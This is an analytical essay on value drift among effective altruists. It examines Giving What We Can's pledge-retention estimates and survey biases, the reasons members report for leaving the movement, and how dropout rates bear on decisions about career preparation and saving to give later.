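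The growth of the organisation's own donation platform may also exaggerate the early fall. The platform automatically records what new pledgers give through it, and Giving What We Can's director at the time thought this helped explain why recent cohorts had high recording rates in their first year. If some of these pledgers later give directly to charities, they will seem to have stopped giving.

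To correct for unrecorded giving, Whitfield multiplied recorded donations by a "recording coefficient" of 114%, which he estimated by asking samples of pledgers what they had actually given. This raises the lifetime figure from $88,200 to about $100,600. Individual surveys of ordinary pledgers gave coefficients from 108% to 129%, and the previous evaluation used 127%. The new coefficient is lower mainly because Whitfield assumed that the records of people who did not reply were right on average. He also applied the same coefficient to every year of the pledge. If people record less of their giving over time but still give as much, the correction should grow each year, and the model exaggerates the decline in giving.

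One of these surveys was sent to pledgers who had recorded no donations for 2023, to check whether they had given anything. Only 48 people replied, about 10%. Of these, 28 said they had given, and the average gift across all 48 was $4,500. If the same were true of all the roughly 5,300 pledgers with no recorded donations, the records would be missing almost $25 million for 2023. By comparison, recorded donations from everyone but the very largest donors averaged about $33 million a year. Whitfield found this implausible and contacted 50 of the people who had not replied, by email and in some cases on LinkedIn. Six gave a figure, and all six said they had given nothing.

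Whitfield reported a significant difference between the two sets of replies (*p* < 0.01), and concluded that people who had given were much more likely to answer the first survey. He is probably right about the direction, but the significance depends on his leaving out two more people who replied to the follow-up without giving an amount. Both said they had donated, though one was unsure how much went to highly effective charities and the other was unsure whether any did. If both count as donors, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.13.

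About 35% of people who had pledged before 2023 recorded a donation that year. If nobody who ignored the first survey gave anything, about 5% of the other 65% did, and the share of pledgers who gave in 2023 is

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.38.

Whitfield rounds this to 40%. (He once describes it as the share who may not be donating, but his calculation gives the share who are.) If the 48 replies were representative, the share would be 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.58, or 73%. The true share is probably closer to 40% than to 73%. Both figures count anyone who gave any amount to a highly effective charity, so the share who gave a full 10% must be smaller. But some of those who gave nothing may not have broken the pledge, because several people in the follow-up said they had no income or meant to give later.

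Some recorded donations may never have happened. Pledgers can report a recurring donation that they make elsewhere, and until recently the database repeated it every year unless they cancelled the entry. Someone who set up a monthly gift in 2018 and stopped it in 2020 could still appear as an active donor in 2024. Pledgers whose only records were these recurring entries were also less likely to answer the survey. A preliminary check suggested that fixing this could cut the estimate of lifetime recorded donations by 20% or more, to around $70,000. In theory the recording coefficient would rise to compensate, but Whitfield expected it to compensate only partly. Donations that never happened inflate the floor in particular, because they build up as pledges get older.

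In a comment on Giving What We Can's Forum summary of the 2025 report, Vasco Grilo, who had analysed the organisation's data before, objected to a line on its website about a "giving community" of 10,957 people, 9,840 of them lifetime members. He thought many readers would take this to mean that nearly all of them were giving, when perhaps only a third had recorded a donation in 2024. In an earlier email to staff, he had pointed out that 34% of those who pledged before 2022 had never recorded a donation. He suggested saying instead that 9,840 people "have pledged" to give.

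Whitfield replied that the line was accurate, since it only stated how many people had pledged. He said that recording donations had never been required, and that many of the most engaged pledgers didn't do it. He saw no reason to think a typical reader would assume 90% were giving, and said the organisation had no reliable estimate of how many were keeping the pledge. He is right that Grilo can't treat everyone who doesn't record donations as a lapsed donor. But his own report had found no meaningful sign that most of these people were giving, so Grilo's wording is safer, because it is true however many of them give.

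### The 2026 evaluation

In *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Whitfield (2026) revised the model again and found that people abandon the 10% Pledge faster than he had estimated a year earlier, but that those who stay give more over time. Lifetime giving is still roughly $100,000 per new pledger, so the two changes must nearly cancel out. The rise in giving partly restores the finding of the 2020–2022 evaluation that Whitfield had dropped in 2025. Under the revised model, about the same total comes from fewer people, and losing one of them after ten years loses more in donations than the constant $8,491 implied.

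He also reports much better retention among people who had taken a Trial Pledge before the 10% Pledge. A Trial Pledge lasts for a limited time and usually covers a smaller share of income. Largely because of this finding, the organisation raised its estimate of the value of a Trial Pledge from about $2,000 to $5,000. One reader welcomed the change because many of the most engaged donors they knew had started with a trial.

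A trial may help people form a habit of giving, or show them that they can afford it. But even if it had no effect on anyone's giving, retention would be higher among 10% pledgers who started with a trial, because most of the people who were going to quit would do so before taking the 10% Pledge. In the 2025 report, only about 10% of Trial Pledges led to a 10% Pledge. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 people will keep giving for decades whichever pledge they take first. If all 100 start with the 10% Pledge, long-term retention is 30%. If they start with a trial, perhaps seven of the 30 and three of the other 70 go on to the 10% Pledge, and retention among those ten is 70%. People who start with a trial also get through some of their first years of giving, when losses are highest, before they are counted as 10% pledgers.

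Comparing everyone who starts a Trial Pledge with everyone who starts a 10% Pledge would avoid counting only the trial's successes, but more committed people may still choose the 10% Pledge. To test whether the trial helps, Giving What We Can could randomly choose which pledge to invite each interested person to start with, then compare how much everyone in each group is giving five years later.

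## Why people leave, and what the estimates mean for career and donation plans

Which precautions make sense depends on why people leave. Someone who worries about drifting away from effective altruism can put the money she plans to donate where she can't later spend it on herself, but this does nothing for a member who still wants to help but can't find a useful job. Most of the evidence on why people leave comes from people who stayed.

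### Reported reasons for leaving

Marisa Jurczyk interviewed 18 members of the EA community for her undergraduate thesis. Fifteen said they would stop being effective altruists if they lost their connection with the community, for instance by losing a job at an EA organisation, moving away from a local group or falling out with other members. Twelve named a competing value, such as family or personal comfort, as a reason why they or others might leave. Only three, none of whom had left, felt that they had drifted. One blamed conflict with other members, one burnout, and one both burnout and a move away from a city with an active community. Jurczyk asked her interviewees to put her in touch with people who had withdrawn, but only two agreed to talk, and both were still substantially involved. Her results are therefore mostly committed members' guesses about what would make them leave.

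The 2019 EA Survey asked respondents about other people's actual departures. Of those who answered, 27% knew someone who had once been engaged and no longer was. The survey asked them to think of one such person who might have been a good fit for the community, and to tick all the reasons that person left. In early 2021, West held 30- to 60-minute calls with about 20 people, mostly organisers of groups outside universities, whom colleagues and others had recommended for their knowledge of retention. The two sources' categories match only roughly, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

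| Reason for leaving | 2019 survey | West's interviewees (about 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest in the ideas, or little motivation | 31% | – |
| Bad experiences with members, conflict or poor cultural fit | 30% | 9 |
| No way to contribute or to act on the ideas | 28% | 11 |
| No friends or community interested in EA | 25% | – |
| Change in life circumstances | 21% | 7 |
| Burnout or mental health | – | 5 |

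When the person who left had been highly engaged, survey respondents were more likely to mention life changes or bad experiences with other members, and less likely to mention a lack of interest. They were also much more likely to say they didn't know why the person had left.

An acquaintance can see that someone moved to another city and stopped coming to events, but not whether she had already stopped caring. A reader of Joey Savoie's post compared this to people who end a relationship because they are moving away, but who would have suggested a long-distance relationship if they had liked their partner more. The survey's wording also steered respondents away from people who left because they disagreed with the movement's basic ideas, since few would call such a person a good fit.

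Survey respondents whose own interest had fallen over the past year gave rather different reasons themselves. The most common was that they had become too busy (18%), followed by a mismatch between their preferred causes and the community's (12%). Only one of West's interviewees mentioned disagreement about causes, perhaps because organisers don't hear about it or because it makes people less keen without making them leave.

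The most common reason West gives for people leaving, that they "can't find a way to contribute", is also the most ambiguous. One commenter suspected that some of these people had only failed to get a job at an EA organisation and had gone on to do valuable work elsewhere. West replied that he wouldn't count this as leaving if EA considerations had motivated the choice. But he thought that some people really had left because they didn't suit a short list of recommended careers and concluded that the movement had no place for them. Better career advice might have helped them, but a commitment device would not have.

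All these answers predate the collapse of FTX. In the follow-up survey by Moss and colleagues, 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more in response to the collapse than it already had, and 41% thought it had a leadership vacuum. Disappointment with the movement's institutions may therefore be a more common reason for leaving than in 2019. Rethink Priorities' *Help needed surveying non-EAs* describes the existing information about why people don't engage as "limited and skewed", and asks members to refer former members to a new survey.

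### When it pays to prepare

Savoie advised people to be wary of putting off their impact for long. Instead of spending eight years building career capital (skills, credentials and contacts that raise later impact), they could gain experience at a charity and do some good in the meantime. He thought a degree mostly signals intelligence and hard work, and a charity that has worked with a volunteer for months already knows whether that person has these qualities. He also recommended credentials that are hard to use outside altruistic work, such as a degree in development economics instead of general economics, so that the easiest jobs to get would be altruistic ones.

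Todd's estimates support the opposite conclusion. If the most engaged members will do much of their good 15 or more years from now, it may be worth spending several years preparing to do better work later.

A simple calculation shows how far the choice depends on the dropout rate. Compare someone who starts useful work now and continues for 40 years with someone who prepares for eight years and then does more valuable work for 32. Suppose that a share *q* of people remain involved after each five-year period, so that *q*^(*t*/5) remain after *t* years. The expected amount of work between years *A* and *B* is then proportional to *q*^(*A*/5) − *q*^(*B*/5). To break even, each year of the later work must be worth

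(1 − *q*^8) / (*q*^1.6 − *q*^8)

times as much as a year of the immediate work. If 10% leave every five years, this is (1 − 0.430)/(0.845 − 0.430), or about 1.4. If nobody leaves, it is simply 40/32.

| Loss every five years | Still involved after eight years | Value needed per year of later work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.25 times |
| 10% | 84% | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 70% | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 57% | 1.9 times |
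| 40% | 44% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 33% | 3.1 times |

Preparation that makes someone twice as effective is easily worthwhile if the dropout rate is the 10–20% that Todd estimated for the most engaged members, but not if it is the roughly 50% in Savoie's count.

The table assumes a constant dropout rate, which matters most when early losses are high. Suppose 50% leave in the first five years, but only 10% of those who remain leave in each later period. The later work then needs to be worth only about 1.5 times as much, because most people who stay past the first five years have long careers under either plan. Todd's declining schedule, with no losses after year 30, gives 1.3. So even an accurate five-year figure isn't enough to compare the plans without some idea of how many people leave later.

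If the preparation itself does half as much good as the immediate work would, the break-even value at 50% loss falls from 3.1 to 2.0. This supports Savoie's suggestion of learning on the job at a charity, even for someone who plans to move on. The risk of dropping out may also differ between the plans, because a person who spends eight years at an ordinary company may have fewer friends in the movement than one who works at an EA organisation. If the loss is 20% every five years during preparation, but 10% every five years afterwards and throughout the other plan, the later work must be worth about 1.7 times as much as the immediate work to break even.

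The calculation counts any work after dropping out as worthless. This is unfair to people who leave the community and keep doing good, and it makes preparation look riskier than it is.

### Saving to give later

A donor who expects to find better charities in a few years may prefer to invest her money first. At a real return of 5% a year, $100 grows to about $128 in five years. If the probability that she still donates it is *p*, the expected donation is

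$100 × 1.05^5 × *p*.

If someone invests $100 for five years at 5% a year, intending to donate it afterwards, the expected donation is about $115 if the chance that they follow through is 90%, $102 if it is 80%, and $64 if it is 50%. Saving breaks even with giving now when the chance is 78%, which corresponds to a loss of nearly 5% a year, about the same as the investment return. But the estimates in the literature are for people who leave or cut back, and some of them might still donate money they had already set aside.

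Savoie recommended that people who don't yet know where to give use a donor-advised fund, which legally commits their money to charity but lets them recommend later which charities receive it. He also suggested monthly donations, or asking an employer to send part of each paycheck straight to charity. In *When should an effective altruist donate* (2019), William MacAskill weighs giving now against saving to give more later, and considers borrowing to give sooner. According to the Forum's *Summary* of the paper, people who expect that weakness of will would stop them from giving later, and who can't solve this with a donor-advised fund, should perhaps give earlier even if it is less effective.

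The fund protects the money from only some kinds of drift. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *DAFs, Wall Street, and the Changing Culture of Giving*, the head of one fund provider says that money in such an account has to go to charity. It does not have to go to an effective charity. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a donor will lose interest in effectiveness within five years and choose a charity that does a tenth as much good per dollar. Her $128 is then worth

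$128 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = $105

in donations to an effective charity, hardly more than the $102 she could expect from an ordinary savings account. If she would only have been tempted to spend the money on herself, and still recommends effective charities, the fund preserves the full $128.

Putting money in a donor-advised fund doesn't guarantee that it will reach a charity soon. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Gilded Giving 2026* (2026) notes that American private foundations must pay out 5% a year, while donor-advised funds have no such requirement. Someone who has lost interest could leave the money there for decades.

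Research on the timing of donations often treats drift as part of a discount rate, along with risks such as human extinction, asset confiscation and the loss of good opportunities. In the standard economic model, if each doubling of annual spending adds the same amount of good, a donor should spend a share of her fund equal to this rate each year. With $100,000 and a rate of 10%, roughly what the early estimates imply for individual drift, she would give $10,000 in the first year. At 0.5%, a tentative figure for long-lived institutions, she would give $500. Unlike most of the other risks, drift is one the donor can reduce. Cutting her yearly chance of drifting from 10% to 5% raises her expected donations by about as much as five or six extra percentage points of investment return.

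Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) gives drift much less weight. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, compared donating now with investing the money for ten years and then donating it. It multiplied three factors: the financial return, the persistence of the funds and the donor's values, and the change in the cost-effectiveness of the best available charities. For donors who want to benefit the long-term future, it estimated a 70% probability that investing would do more good. On average, investing did nine times as much good, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40 times. Persistence had the least influence of the three factors because Founders Pledge assumed that a well-designed fund, legally obliged to spend its money on charity, could remove most of the risk.

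A donor who invests through her own savings account can't assume she will still donate the money later. If she has a 10% chance of drifting each year, her persistence factor after ten years is 0.9^10, or 0.35. If the factor in Founders Pledge's model is close to one, using 0.35 instead would cut the average advantage of investing from nine times to about three. For donors who want to help people alive today, the average would fall from 2.1 to 0.7, so giving now would be better. Investing is still better in the long-term case because the surveyed experts expected researchers to find much better charities within ten years. Founders Pledge calls this the most uncertain part of the model, and the experts did not all agree. A commenter on the Forum's *Summary* pointed out that MacAskill's paper came out before the current boom in AI, which for some donors greatly changes the value of waiting.

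### The case against binding oneself

All this advice aims to protect a person's present values, but she may change them for good reasons. A device that prevents drift can also prevent her from acting on what she has learned. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, MacAskill thinks people should defer to their future selves if their later values come from good processes. A future self who has deliberated and understands more deserves this deference, but one who becomes rich and then decides that rich people needn't donate much is open to suspicion.

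This is a sensible rule, but the person applying it is the one whose values have changed, and she will probably think they changed for good reasons. As a partial remedy, Meissner suggested writing a letter to your future self that lists the kinds of change you would accept, such as those that come from knowing more about moral philosophy. Your future self can still ignore the letter, but will find it harder to claim that a convenient change was carefully considered.

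Commitment devices also vary a lot in how much they limit someone who later changes their mind. Anyone can cancel a monthly donation in a few minutes. Giving to a donor-advised fund is irreversible, but it ties up only the money already in the fund and leaves the choice of charity open. A specialised degree takes years and may commit someone to one cause. Nine of Jurczyk's 18 interviewees had changed causes since joining the movement, and a degree in development economics would be much less useful to someone who later decided to work on animal welfare. Savoie's advice is therefore more convincing for savings than for education.

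The estimates are also a poor guide to any one person's risk. A loss of 40% over five years could mean that everyone has a 40% risk, or that half have a 10% risk and half a 70% risk. In the career calculation above, later work must be worth 2.3 times as much at a 40% risk, 1.4 times at 10% and 6.9 times at 70%, so advice based on the average would suit neither half. A person's engagement gives some indication of which half they belong to. Their confidence seems to give less, since most of the drifters Savoie talked to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Half of Jurczyk's interviewees thought they were unlikely to drift, and only two put their own risk near the average.

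Supportive friends and communities may do more to keep people involved than any commitment device. In the 2019 survey, 43% of respondents named personal contacts as important for keeping them involved, and 27% named a local group. Friends and community were also the most common reason for staying in West's interviews, mentioned by 12 people. A member of CEA's 2011 team commented under Savoie's post that making a few very altruistic friends had made a huge difference to what she did. She doubted that all her colleagues would have been as committed if they had never met.

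However, these answers come from people who stayed, and who have had more time to make friends in the movement. Without comparable answers from people who left, it is hard to tell how far friendship keeps people involved and how far it results from staying. Relying on the community also carries a risk. Two of Jurczyk's interviewees who worked at EA organisations said that losing their job might lead them to leave the movement altogether.

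Some of the suggestions West collected are meant to help when members' circumstances change. Groups could keep including members in online activities after they move away, choose older organisers who are less likely to move, and make it easier for women with children to take part. Other suggestions, such as having a contact person for members who are struggling, addressed burnout. West passed these ideas on without endorsing them and gave no data on how well they work.
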